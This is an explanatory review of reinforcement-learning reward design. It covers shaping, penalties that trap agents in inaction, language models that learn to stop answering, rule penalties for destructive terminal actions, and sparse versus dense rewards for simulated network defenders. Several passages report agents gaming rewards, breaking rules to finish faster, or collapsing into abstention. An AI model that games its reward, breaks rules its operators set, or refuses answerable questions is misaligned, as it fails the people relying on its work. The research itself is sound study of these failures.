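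The first condition is especially important for language models that train with group relative policy optimization, since the model learns nothing from a group of failed attempts with equal rewards. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, all attempts fail in 66% of groups of eight. At a success rate of 1%, all attempts fail in 92% of groups. In *Tev*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) trained models on long computer tasks, such as rebuilding a sales database from damaged files. A program scored the model's files from 0 to 1 by how much of the work was complete. The model's reward was a quarter of its last score, plus 1 if it passed.

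All eight attempts in one group failed. One built a complete database but didn't submit it, two submitted incomplete databases, and five ran out of context, the amount of text the model can process at once. All eight would get the same pass-or-fail reward, but the progress scores ranked them.

This works only because Hu and colleagues broke the rule that the final potential should be zero. Following it would have given every attempt the same total progress reward. Their 27-billion-parameter model solved 28% of a set of computing and mathematics tasks within five attempts, a 65% improvement over the model they started from. That gain comes from new training tasks as well as shaping.

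A step penalty can also provide early feedback, at least for value-based agents. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) trained deep Q-networks on a version of Mountain Car with a deeper valley, which made the goal harder to find by chance. It used either a reward of 1 at the goal or a penalty of −1 per step, with 2,048 runs per condition. In some conditions, it also returned the car to its starting point at random times during training.

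With the goal reward, a moderate rate of resets helped the car find the goal more often and learn faster. With the step penalty, resets made little difference, and the highest rates slightly hurt performance. Zhou and colleagues conclude that finding the goal was no longer the bottleneck. This is indirect evidence that the penalty helps, and learning speeds under the two rewards aren't directly comparable because the researchers tuned the learning settings separately for each. For example, the learning rate was 40 times as high with the step penalty.

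The result may not hold for policy gradient methods. As long as every episode still runs to the time limit, a step penalty gives every episode the same return, so an agent that compares each return with the average learns nothing.

A step penalty also gives less guidance than a reward for progress. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that turns a crystal to a target orientation for X-ray measurements. One version received −1 per step and +100 at the target. Another also earned rewards that depended on the direction and size of each turn. Over five runs of each, the first version learned more slowly but reached the same final performance.

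### Direction and size

Reward shaping can speed up learning even when rewards are not delayed. *Direct Shape Optimization Through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Viquerat, Rabault and colleagues, 2020) used PPO to design wing-like shapes. In each episode, the agent took a single action that produced a complete shape, then received a reward based on the shape's lift-to-drag ratio in an airflow simulation. A plain cylinder scored 0.

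Doubling every positive reward but not the negative ones cut the training needed to reach the plateau from about 3,000 shapes to 1,500, and slightly raised the average score there. The shapes kept the same ranking by reward, so the rewards still encouraged the policy to do the task. The change may have helped by favouring varied attempts. For example, a policy that earns 4 and −2 equally often has the same average reward as one that always earns 1, but after the doubling their averages are 3 and 2.

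Shaping does little to speed up learning when the original reward is already informative. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a simulated humanoid robot to run. The basic reward measured how closely the robot followed a commanded speed at every step. The researchers then added rewards for an upright body, a set height and well-aligned legs, either directly or as changes in potential.

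All three versions, each run ten times, performed similarly after 1,000 rounds of training. The potential-based version learned only slightly faster than the others. Its main advantages were that it varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95 compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for no shaping, and that it was much less sensitive to the size of the added rewards. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weights from a tenth to ten times their usual values, large direct rewards made the robot neglect the basic task. Rewarding an upright body, for example, conflicts with the natural sway of running. The potential-based version wasn't strictly neutral, because the researchers left out the discount in the shaping formula to make training more stable.

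Potential-based shaping can help or hinder a critic, depending on how the critic represents the task. Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how a critic learns the values of a fixed policy from a set of features that describe each state. The critic learned faster with a dense reward than with a sparse one. Shaping sped up learning when the values left to learn depended mostly on features that vary a lot between states. A potential that was a scaled copy of the true values didn't change the rate of learning. The analysis doesn't cover learning while the policy is also changing.

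An added reward that helps early in training can later become a problem because of its size. Under Hu and colleagues' scheme, any attempt that passes earns 1.25 and any that fails earns at most 0.25, so a failed attempt never earns more than a successful one. But a policy that never succeeds can still earn more on average than one that sometimes does. A policy that passes 10% of the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.125, while one that always gets 90% of the way and never finishes averages 0.225.

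One remedy is to reduce the added reward as the agent improves. *AtomicRL* (2026) reports that on long robotic manipulation tasks, dense progress rewards sped up early learning, while success was still rare, but became less useful later. With the paper's own training method, rewards for completing whole subtasks worked better than the denser ones. The researchers therefore steadily lowered the weight of the shaping reward during training, so that the reward for finishing the task mattered more and more.

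## Why can penalties stop an agent from acting?

Penalties for mistakes apply from the first episode, but the agent gets the reward for success only once it can sometimes do the task. Early in training, attempting the task can therefore earn less reward than doing nothing. An agent that settles on doing nothing useful is in the inaction trap.

Suppose that reaching a goal earns 1, each mistake costs 1/128, and standing still is free. Without a discount, three policies have these expected returns:

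| Policy | Success rate | Mistakes per episode | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner who tries | 5% | 10 | 0.05 − 0.078 = −0.028 |
| Standing still | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Skilled agent who tries | 90% | 2 | 0.90 − 0.016 = 0.884 |

The penalty doesn't change which policy is best, because the skilled policy still earns far more than the others. But a beginning agent has no experience of that policy. Its own attempts earn less than standing still, and if it makes ten mistakes per episode, they will continue to earn less until its success rate passes 10/128, or 7.8%.

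An agent can avoid a penalty for mistakes by staying where it is, but it can escape a step penalty only by ending the episode.

### Why the agent may not recover

A policy gradient turns this small disadvantage into a lasting habit. Let x be the probability that the agent tries the task at all, with x = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) for some parameter v. The average gradient with respect to v is

x(1 − x) × (expected return of trying − expected return of standing still)

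For the beginner the bracket is −0.028, so v falls and attempts become rarer. The agent may also be getting better at the task, and if its success rate passes 7.8% before attempts become too rare, the bracket turns positive and v rises again. At x = 0.5 the beginner succeeds once in 40 episodes, but at x = 0.01 it succeeds once in 2,000, so it has almost nothing to learn from. The factor x(1 − x) also shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.01, which slows any recovery.

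Chance makes the problem worse. In 36% of batches of 20 attempts, no attempt succeeds and every return is negative.

The same trap exists for language models that may decline to answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied a rule meant to discourage made-up answers. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model should answer if it is more likely right than wrong.

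Suppose a third of the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct answer, and the rest are hard, with a 20% chance. Answering an easy question earns 0.8 on average and answering a hard one earns −0.6, so answering every question earns an average of −0.13 per question. If one shared parameter sets the probability of answering for all questions, training lowers that probability, and the model stops answering the easy questions along with the hard ones.

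Language-model training usually includes a second term that keeps the model close to its original version. This term does not stop the slide, because Che and colleagues proved that its gradient contains the same factor x(1 − x) and shrinks along with the reward gradient. Meanwhile, the average training reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so the training curve shows steady improvement even as the model answers fewer questions.

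The collapse into abstaining requires three conditions: answering every question loses reward on average, decisions on different questions depend on a shared, bounded signal of confidence, and the model can choose to abstain during training. A policy with a separate parameter for every question does not collapse. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the model stopped answering questions it could still solve within the first ten updates under this rule. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed but later escaped.

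A smaller penalty may not help if the method normalises rewards within a group, as group relative policy optimization does. When attempts are rare, a group of eight contains at most one. After normalisation, that attempt has an advantage of +2.65 if its total reward is positive and −2.65 if it is negative, whatever the size of the reward. Suppose the penalty for each of the beginner's mistakes is only 0.001. Trying now has a positive expected return of 0.04, but 95% of attempts still end slightly below zero, and each of these discourages trying as strongly as a success encourages it. The agent would still drift towards inaction.

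Che and colleagues trained a model without the option to abstain. For every question, it outputs an answer and a confidence level, and the reward depends on both the answer and the accuracy of the confidence level. After training, a confidence threshold determines which answers to withhold. Because the model answers every question during training, it keeps receiving feedback. In their tests, it answered more questions, more accurately and with better-calibrated confidence.

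The size of a penalty also matters when abstaining is not the issue. In a grid world with lava, *ROSARL* (2023) compared penalties between 0 and 5 for entering the lava. Agents with large penalties took longer to settle on a policy, while agents with small ones settled on unsafe policies. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues trained PPO agents with memory and gave no penalty for failure, because in their experience such a penalty usually makes policies too conservative. They did not report a comparison.

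### Agents on a hidden path

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of the trap. The agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path, and it can see only its own position and the goal. A step off the path counts as a fall and sends the agent back to the start. The path stays the same throughout an episode, which lasts at most 128 steps, and changes for the next one. A good agent therefore tries an unknown step, remembers whether it was safe, and after each fall retraces the part of the path it has already found.

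They trained the agents with PPO for 20 million steps under four reward schemes:

- The goal-only scheme gave 1 for reaching the goal and nothing else.
- The fall-penalty scheme also subtracted 1/128 for each step off the path.
- The progress-bonus scheme added 0.1 for each step forward along the path.
- The revisit-bonus scheme added about 0.0008 for each return to a tile that the agent had already visited, which is irrelevant to the task.

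Each agent used one of five memory networks or, as a control, no memory. The table shows the task score, which is the share of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over the last fifth of training and over ten runs.

| Memory network | Goal only | Fall penalty | Progress bonus | Revisit bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
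| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A penalty of less than a hundredth of the goal reward reduced every type of agent's performance to zero. Over the last 80% of training, the typical penalised agent never fell, and all its episodes ran to the time limit. The agents' policies stayed highly random, but the agents moved only among tiles they had learned were safe.

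An agent that makes only safe moves always gets a return of 0. Its critic soon predicts 0 too, so every advantage is close to zero and the agent gets almost no signal to change. Randomness in the policy doesn't help, because it only varies which safe move the agent makes. Malegaonkar and colleagues report that the penalised agents never reached the goal in 20 million steps. These agents therefore had no successful experience to learn from, and a better critic could not have fixed that.

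The penalty leaves the best policy unchanged only if the agent already knows the path and can therefore avoid every fall. When each episode has a new hidden path, even an excellent agent has to risk some falls to find it, so the penalty lowers the best achievable return and could make a slightly more cautious policy the best one.

Agents with memory could still earn more by trying than by freezing. Some escaped the trap under the same penalty, by a method described below. By the end of training, those with GatedDeltaNet reached the goal in 63% of episodes and fell seven times per episode, for an undiscounted return of about 0.63 − 7/128 = 0.58. Those with the weaker GRU network reached it in 22% of episodes and fell 14 times per episode, for a return of about 0.11. The frozen agents earned 0, so they did worse on the penalised reward as well as on the task score. For the agent without memory,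 freezing may have been the best option. At its 6% success rate under the goal-only scheme, its return would be negative if it fell eight or more times per episode.

The revisit bonus did nearly as much damage as the fall penalty, and the calculation at the start of the section suggests why. An agent that paces between two safe tiles for a whole episode collects about 0.1, which is far less than the goal reward but more than the expected return from trying for the goal with a 5% success rate. The bonus discourages attempts by making the safe alternative worth slightly more than zero, while the fall penalty does so by making the expected return from trying slightly negative. The progress bonus, by contrast, gives a beginner an immediate reward for moving in the right direction.

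### How novelty bonuses freed the agents

Malegaonkar and colleagues then kept the fall penalty and added a novelty bonus, testing two existing methods. E3B gives a bonus at every step, which is larger when an observation differs from those earlier in the episode. NovelD gives a bonus only when the agent visits a place for the first time in an episode and that place is less familiar, over all of training, than the previous one.

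| Memory network | Fall penalty alone | With E3B | With NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| LSTM | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| RetNet | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| No memory | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Both bonuses got all the agents with memory moving again, but how well each agent did depended on its network. A novelty bonus makes an agent try unknown tiles, but the agent still has to remember the result. RetNet and GatedDeltaNet did about as well as they did with the same bonuses and no penalty. The agent without memory gained almost nothing.

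E3B's average bonus per step was 2.6 times the fall penalty, while NovelD's was only 0.3 times the penalty. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus can free the agent to act without outweighing the penalty. However, the average doesn't show how NovelD's bonus is distributed across steps. That bonus totals about 0.29 over a 128-step episode, and if it were split evenly among 20 first visits, each would earn almost twice the fall penalty. The bonus could then outweigh the penalty at the steps where the agent has to take a risk.

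The reported times of first success are also hard to interpret. Some are under 500 steps, although the agents collected 8,192 steps before each update and were tested only after every tenth round. Whether an agent ever reached the goal is more informative than the exact time.

Novelty bonuses are not potential-based, so they can change which policy is best. Adding the E3B bonus to the progress bonus lowered RetNet's success from 0.75 to 0.61. With the goal-only reward, making the E3B bonus about three times as large reduced success to zero in both networks tested, though with only one run each.

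### A penalty that did no such harm

The same kind of penalty had little effect in a second environment, where the agent sees an object near its starting point, walks down a corridor to a junction, and has to choose the matching object. Malegaonkar and colleagues penalized every action except doing nothing by 1/845, where 845 is the time limit.

| Memory network | Goal only | Movement penalty |
|---|---|---|
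| GRU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LSTM | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RetNet | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

No network collapsed. The penalty may have slightly reduced the performance of the two best networks, but the differences are small compared with the spread between runs.

The paper's main text attributes this to the lack of a safe state in which the agent can stay without penalty. But its appendix describes a penalty-free action as a "zero-cost sanctuary", so an agent could have avoided the penalty by repeating that action. A better explanation is that untrained agents succeed far more often here. An agent that walks to the junction and guesses is right half the time, so its average reward exceeds its penalties if the attempt takes fewer than about 420 moves. On the hidden path, an untrained agent is much less likely to succeed by guessing.

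### A robot arm that avoids contact

In robotics, the penalty is often for collisions, even though the task requires contact. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, trained a simulated arm to press a button on a box. The arm earned a reward for pushing the button down and a much smaller one for getting close to it. It lost reward in proportion to the penalty's weight when it hit any other part of the box. They used Domino, which trains several policies at once to do the same task in different ways, with soft actor-critic as the underlying learner.

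With the ordinary penalty, Domino's policies learned the task. When the researchers greatly increased the penalty, the policies no longer touched the object, and their final returns were close to zero over five runs. An arm that hasn't learned to aim often hits the box, so the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to avoid all contact.

More random exploration made agents more likely to avoid the box. Even with the ordinary penalty, agents that explored by adding noise to their network's parameters collided with the box so often that their final policies tended to avoid it. In the opening calculation, noise increases the number of mistakes per attempt, so an agent needs a higher success rate before trying has a better expected reward than not trying.

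Braun and colleagues avoided the problem with a warm start. Before training the policies, they used an evolution strategy to search over whole arm movements, each a smooth curve defined by a few control points, and kept the best quarter of those it found. During training, half of every batch came from these movements and half from the agent's own experience. The learner therefore had examples of successful contact from its first update, even if its own policy rarely produced them.

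With the enlarged penalty, returns still fell, but all the policies solved the task. The comparison was fair in that both methods used the same total number of simulated steps. The result also fits how the two methods learn. A search over whole movements can adopt one that presses the button as soon as it finds it, whereas a policy that changes step by step has to go through a stage of clumsy, heavily penalised contact. The small number of control points probably made the search easier too.

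### Making inaction cost something

Another remedy is to penalize inaction. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) reports a milder form of the problem in a walking robot. The robot earned its task reward only at the end of the episode but received penalties throughout, which were larger while it walked. It learned to wait until the last moment and then run to the target, so the researchers added a small penalty for waiting far from the target.

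*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar penalty when training language-model agents to do household tasks and online shopping through text. Without it, the agents often repeat an impossible action, or cycle between a fridge and a microwave, until they run out of steps. The penalty subtracts a small amount from the reward whenever an action leads to an observation the agent has already received in the same episode.

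In the household tasks, impossible actions tend to return the same message. The first isn't penalized, because the message is new, but each later one is, even if the agent tries a different impossible action. The environment writes the message, so the agent can't avoid the penalty by rewording its command and has to reach a new state. On both sets of tasks, agents trained this way succeeded more often than those trained with recent alternative methods and made fewer invalid and repeated moves.

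A penalty of this kind would also penalize the frozen agents on the hidden path, which moved back and forth over familiar tiles. It would penalize falls as well, since a fall returns the agent to the familiar starting point, but agents could no longer avoid a penalty by staying safe.

### The case for combining penalties with other rewards

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, argue that the problem blamed on penalties comes from how designers combine them with other rewards. They focus on agents that make phone calls and handle customer service for users. Such an agent can resolve a billing dispute but break rules in the process, for example by calling outside business hours. Rewarding only the outcome cannot discourage this, and may encourage it if breaking the rule saves time. Li works at Pine AI, which builds such agents. A coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the researchers'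 direction.

Their argument starts from group-based training, where an attempt affects the policy only if its reward differs from the group's average. Let O be the outcome reward of an attempt and Φ its total from rewards and penalties along the way, with weight β. The combined reward is

R = O + βΦ

The group's average reward is the average of O plus β times the average of Φ. Subtracting it from R gives each attempt's deviation:

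R − R̄ = (O − Ō) + β(Φ − Φ̄)

Squaring this and averaging over the group gives the variance:

Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(O, Φ)

If the attempts all fail or all succeed, O is the same for each of them. The first and last terms are then zero and only β²Var(Φ) remains, so the group contributes to learning only if the attempts differ in Φ.

Li and Shi argue that penalties meet this condition more reliably than progress rewards do. Usually some attempts break a rule and others don't, and a program can often detect the violations. But on a hard task, every attempt may fail to make measurable progress. Li and Shi examined 156 attempts at software repairs by a 30-billion-parameter model, where the share of tests passed could have served as a progress reward. That share was zero in every attempt.

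Variance guarantees an update, but the update can point in the wrong direction. Suppose eight attempts all fail and three of them break a rule once. After normalisation, those three have an advantage of −1.29 and the other five have +0.77, whatever the value of β. An attempt that did nothing broke no rule, so it is among the five, and training makes doing nothing more likely.

Li and Shi saw this result when they trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematical proofs, with a penalty for each proof step that produced an error and no other reward. All three runs ended with a success rate of essentially zero, because a model can avoid every penalty by attempting no steps. This failure is simpler than the one on the hidden path. Without a reward for success, doing nothing is the best policy, whereas the hidden-path agents stopped acting even though a reward of 1 was available.

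Adding a credit for progress to the error penalty rescued one run completely, but the other two still collapsed. The three reward schemes without penalties never collapsed in any run. The researchers regard only this overall pattern as reliable because the exact scores varied a lot.

### Fewer violations on a terminal benchmark

In the full method, a program checks each action against a set of rules. It subtracts a penalty from any action that breaks a rule and adds a credit to any that meets a requirement. The method normalises these rewards separately from the outcome reward before combining them, so the variance formula illustrates the idea but not the exact update.

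Li and Shi tested this on TerminalBench, where an agent types real commands into a computer, and penalised destructive actions such as deleting a database. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with each reward.

| Measure | Outcome reward and penalties | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |
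| Task success | 0.097 | 0.122 |

With penalties, violations fell by more than 80%, and the ranges of the individual runs did not overlap. The agent remained active, and its violations fell from almost one per productive action to about one per twenty. Task success was similar, given the variation between runs, but very low in both cases. The result shows that penalties can make a weak agent less destructive without stopping it from acting, but not whether they would reduce a capable agent's success.

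Tests on simpler system-administration and customer-service tasks partly fill this gap. Agents trained only on outcomes broke rules in nearly every episode, for example by repeating a request right after it was refused. With the full method, almost all episodes were free of violations, success rates stayed high, and the agents took about as many actions as before.

### Four rules for penalties

From these experiments, Li and Shi derive four rules.

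Penalties should target specific actions, never a lack of progress, because penalising unproductive steps encourages the agent to take no steps. Dupty and colleagues successfully penalised repeated observations, which seems to conflict with this. The effect may depend on whether the agent can end the episode. If it can, it can avoid the penalty by giving up, but if it must act at every turn until its steps run out, it is penalised for doing nothing new.

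The collapse on mathematical proofs supports keeping the outcome reward as the agent's main reason to act, but that reward is not always enough to keep it acting. In a simulation of an airline's customer service, the researchers added general rules, such as confirming before making a change, that had little to do with whether the customer got the right result. Within a few rounds of training, the agent avoided risky changes altogether. Rules tied to the task, such as looking up a reservation before modifying it, did not cause a collapse, but agents trained with them did no better on average than agents trained on the outcome alone.

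Pairing each penalty with a credit for the right action can keep the agent from drifting towards inaction when every attempt in a group fails. The outcome reward can't prevent the drift in that case, but the credit makes an attempt that does the right thing score higher than one that does nothing. In ablations that removed parts of the method one at a time or together, learning was slower and less stable without the credit.

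**The right action should be reachable and hard to fake.** A credit is useless if the agent never takes the action that earns it. In one test, an agent had to read an access file and request permission before it could write to a protected file. The untrained model never read the access file, even though its instructions included the rule, and every method that relied on rewards alone ended with a success rate of 0%. One scripted demonstration raised the success rate to 100%. The full method therefore starts with a few demonstrations, then phases out the penalties and credits once the agent reliably follows the rules.

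The second half of this rule is to avoid letting a model judge compliance. Li and Shi compared a fixed program with a copy of the trained model acting as judge. The judge caught every violation, but about 6% of the violations it reported were false. Agents trained with the program committed 0.38 violations per episode, compared with 0.94 for agents trained with the judge. The program-trained agents' success rate averaged 0.33 over three runs, compared with zero for the judge-trained agents, but the spread suggests that one run succeeded and two failed.

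Over five runs on the simpler tasks, only the complete method reliably combined high success with few violations. When the method kept the penalties but dropped the credits and demonstrations, results varied too much from run to run. This supports the claim that penalties need to be combined with other rewards, since adding a penalty alone risks inconsistent results.

On the hidden path, the rules that mattered most were to credit safe steps and to give the agents a realistic chance of reaching the goal. The scheme did neither, and the agents froze even though it satisfied the first two rules. The fall penalty applied to a specific action that a program could check, and the goal reward remained in place. The progress bonus would have credited safe steps, but Malegaonkar and colleagues tested it only without the penalty.

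## Which rewards give the best and most consistent results?

Bates and colleagues trained simulated network defenders with five reward functions and judged them all by the same task score. The two best rewards were sparse. The evidence that sparse rewards also made training more consistent is weaker, because the measures behind it have serious flaws.

### Five rewards for one defender

Most of the experiments used Yawning Titan, a simple network simulator. The machines form a line, and an attacker enters at one end and spreads from machine to machine. At each step, the attacker has a 90% chance of launching an attack, which always succeeds, and otherwise does nothing. The defender can scan the network or restore a machine. In an extended version, the defender can also place a decoy, which can stop an attack.

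| Reward | Name in the study | Amount at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-network reward | Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised |
| Total-loss penalty | Sparse negative | −1 if every machine is compromised |
| Combined reward | Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above |
| Per-machine penalty | Dense negative | −1 for each compromised machine |
| Per-machine penalty with action costs | Complex dense negative | The same, plus −0.5 for restoring a machine, −0.25 for placing a decoy and −0.1 for doing nothing |

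The two dense rewards represent the kind that designers usually build into such simulators.

Bates and colleagues trained the defenders with PPO on networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 machines, with 25 runs per condition. They also varied who moves first. In the standard order, the attacker moves first and the defender can respond before the simulator computes the reward. In the reverse order, the defender moves first. In the mixed order, these two orders alternate, so the attacker sometimes acts twice in a row.

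The task score is the average number of compromised machines, so lower is better. When the attacker moves first, the best possible score is 0.90, because the attacker compromises one machine in 90% of steps and a perfect defender restores it immediately. When the defender moves first and can use decoys, the best possible score is 0.

### Fewer compromised machines with sparse rewards

The table shows the results with decoys available. Each number in parentheses is how many of the 25 runs found the best possible policy. Bates and colleagues did not count these runs for the mixed order, where the best possible score is hard to calculate.

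| Reward | All sizes and orders | 50 machines, attacker first | 50 machines, defender first | 50 machines, mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-network reward | 2.69 | 0.90 (25) | 1.36 (23) | 26.98 |
| Total-loss penalty | 10.29 | 22.84 (0) | 24.33 (0) | 33.10 |
| Combined reward | 2.00 | 0.90 (25) | 0.81 (24) | 18.04 |
| Per-machine penalty | 6.29 | 12.53 (0) | 8.42 (0) | 32.39 |
| Per-machine penalty with action costs | 6.21 | 10.05 (0) | 6.71 (0) | 31.44 |

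When the attacker moves first, the best policy is to restore a machine at every step. Every agent with the clean-network or combined reward learned this policy, but agents with dense rewards placed decoys instead in 12 to 19 of every 100 steps. Removing the decoys helped the dense-reward agents only a little. On 50 machines, 2 of 25 runs with the per-machine penalty then found the best policy, as did 4 of 25 runs with added action penalties.

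The overall averages depend heavily on the hardest of the 15 conditions, the mixed order with 50 machines. Without it, the clean-network reward averages 0.96 and the combined reward 0.86, while both dense rewards stay around 4.4. Sparse rewards therefore have a broad advantage over dense ones, but the combined reward's lead over the clean-network reward comes almost entirely from that one condition. The clean-network reward did better than the combined reward on networks of 2, 5 and 10 machines.

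The average score of 6.21 for the reward with action costs is doubtful. The breakdown by network size averages 7.63, and it includes a score of 8.73 on a network of five machines, which is impossible. Either average is far worse than those of the two best rewards, but it's unclear which dense reward did better.

The pattern was similar for deep Q-networks, which averaged 1.48 with the clean-network reward, 1.12 with the combined reward, and 3.80 and 5.44 with the dense rewards. When the defender moved first and could place decoys, however, the per-machine penalty gave the best average, 0.77, compared with 1.25 for the combined reward and 2.12 for the clean-network reward.

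### A sparse reward that comes often

The +1 reward is sparse in the sense that only one state, a clean network, earns it, but a defender that has learned to restore the right machine earns it at every step. Every episode starts with a clean network, and in one episode in ten the attacker is idle on the first step, so even a defender that does nothing useful earns the reward on that step.

The defender therefore only has to preserve a good state that it has already seen. This is very different from finding a goal at the end of a hidden path, which an untrained agent may never reach.

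The reward can lose its advantage when it becomes rarer. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), an earlier and smaller version of the study, compared three of the rewards. If the defender moves first and has no decoys, the attacker moves last, so the network is clean at the end of a step only if the attacker was idle. Even a perfect defender then earns the clean-network reward in only 10% of steps.

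| Machines | Clean-network reward | Per-machine penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 |

The clean-network reward was better on the two smallest networks and worse on the others. In the 2026 study, all 25 runs on ten machines found the best policy when the clean-network reward was combined with a penalty for a total loss, compared with 10 of 25 with the clean-network reward alone. The penalty probably helps by giving a weak defender some feedback before the defender can keep the network clean.

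### Why a penalty for disaster fades

The total-loss penalty did badly on its own because it provides less information as the agent improves. An untrained defender of a small network often loses every machine, so it learns to avoid that. Once it can reliably save at least one machine, all its returns are zero and learning stops, as it did for the frozen agents on the hidden path.

The agent also has no reason to do more than avoid the penalty, because losing 49 of 50 machines earns the same reward as losing none. When the attacker moved first, agents trained with this penalty had an average training return of 0.0, the highest possible, even though an average of 9.3 machines were compromised.

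In a large network, the penalty is rare from the start. An attacker that takes one machine per successful attack needs about 56 steps to capture 50 machines even if the defender does nothing, and each machine the defender restores delays the attacker further.

The clean-network reward has the opposite property, since it arrives more often as the defender gets better.

### Sign, shifts and scale

The three rewards that did badly are all negative, so the sign of the reward might explain the results. To test this, Bates and colleagues trained two more sets of agents on ten machines. One set received the clean-network reward minus 1, which is 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. The other set received +1 for each uncompromised machine, which is the per-machine penalty plus 10. Every episode lasts 100 steps, so adding these constants can't change which policy is best.

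The table shows the scores with decoys available, again with the number of runs that found the best policy.

| Reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-network reward | 0.90 (25) | 0 (25) | 0.99 |
| Clean-network reward minus 1 | 0.90 (25) | 0 (25) | 1.22 |
| Per-machine penalty | 1.82 (7) | 1.48 (4) | 6.33 |
| +1 per uncompromised machine | 1.64 (12) | 1.15 (15) | 6.80 |

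Sparsity mattered more than sign. Making the sparse reward negative did little harm, and the dense reward did not perform nearly as well as the sparse one even when made positive. But sign may have mattered somewhat, because when the defender moved first, agents trained with the positive version of the dense reward found the best policy in 15 runs instead of 4.

In a second test, Bates and colleagues subtracted a constant c, between −0.5 and 1.5, from the clean-network reward at every step. At first these shifts had a large effect on performance. They traced this to standard PPO software, which limits the combined length of the policy and critic gradients. Subtracting c from every reward changes the values the critic has to learn by −c/(1 − γ), or −100 for c = 1 and γ = 0.99. The critic's errors are then large, so its gradient makes up most of the combined length.

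Suppose the limit is 1 and the policy's gradient has a length of 1. With no shift, the critic's gradient was on average 4.3 times as long as the policy's, so if the two have separate parameters, the software scales the policy's gradient down to 23% of its length. At c = 1.5, the ratio was 14.4, and the software scales the policy's gradient down to 7%.

Bates and colleagues then gave the policy and the critic separate networks and limits, and tuned some other settings. Without decoys, 249 of 250 runs in the two fixed orders found the best policy, across all five shifts. With decoys and the mixed order, scores still ranged from 2.02 to 4.98, and the largest shift did worst.

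This supports the clipping explanation but doesn't prove it, because several things changed at once. It is also hard to reconcile with the first test, in which the clean-network reward minus 1 (a shift of c = 1) did well with the standard software.

Changing the software settings also affected the unshifted reward. Without decoys and with the defender first, the number of successful runs rose from 10 to 25. With decoys and the mixed order, the score worsened from 0.99 to 2.69. The settings could therefore matter as much as the choice of reward. The main comparison used the default settings for every reward.

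The scale of dense rewards may also explain their poor results. On 50 machines, the per-machine penalty can reach −50 in a single step, while the clean-network reward never exceeds 1. The critic has to learn much larger values, which could impair the policy in the same way as a constant shift. Neither test rules this out, because the positive version of the dense reward has the same range as the negative one. Dividing the dense reward by the number of machines would distinguish the two explanations.

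### Were the results more consistent?

In their summary for general readers, Bates and colleagues describe agents with the simplest sparse rewards as "far more reproducibly trained" than agents with dense rewards. They measure reliability by stability during a run and by the spread across runs.

| Reward | Instability within a run (thousandths) | Spread across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-network reward | 0.11 | 0.12 |
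| Total-loss penalty | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Combined reward | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Per-machine penalty | 2.33 | 0.12 |
| Per-machine penalty with action costs | 2.45 | 0.31 |

Training with dense rewards was more than 20 times as unstable by the first measure, but scale alone could account for most of the difference. This measure uses the training return instead of the number of compromised machines, and the returns have different scales. Over 100 steps, the clean-network return lies between 0 and 100. The lowest possible per-machine return is −5,000 on 50 machines and averages −1,740 over the five network sizes, so its range is on average about 17 times as wide.

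Chan and colleagues, who devised the measure, recommend dividing it by each algorithm's range of performance, from its starting level to the 95th percentile. They also rank the algorithms within each task before averaging over tasks. Bates and colleagues' formula includes neither step.

Training return can be steady even when performance isn't. For example, if a policy swings between two and four compromised machines during training, its return stays at 0 under the clean-network reward but swings between −200 and −400 under the per-machine reward. The total-loss penalty produced some of the steadiest training returns, even though its agents performed worst.

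Another problem with the earlier study is that Bates and colleagues averaged the training curves of all 25 runs before measuring their stability, which smooths out most of the fluctuations in individual runs. In the 2026 study, they measured each run separately and then averaged the results.

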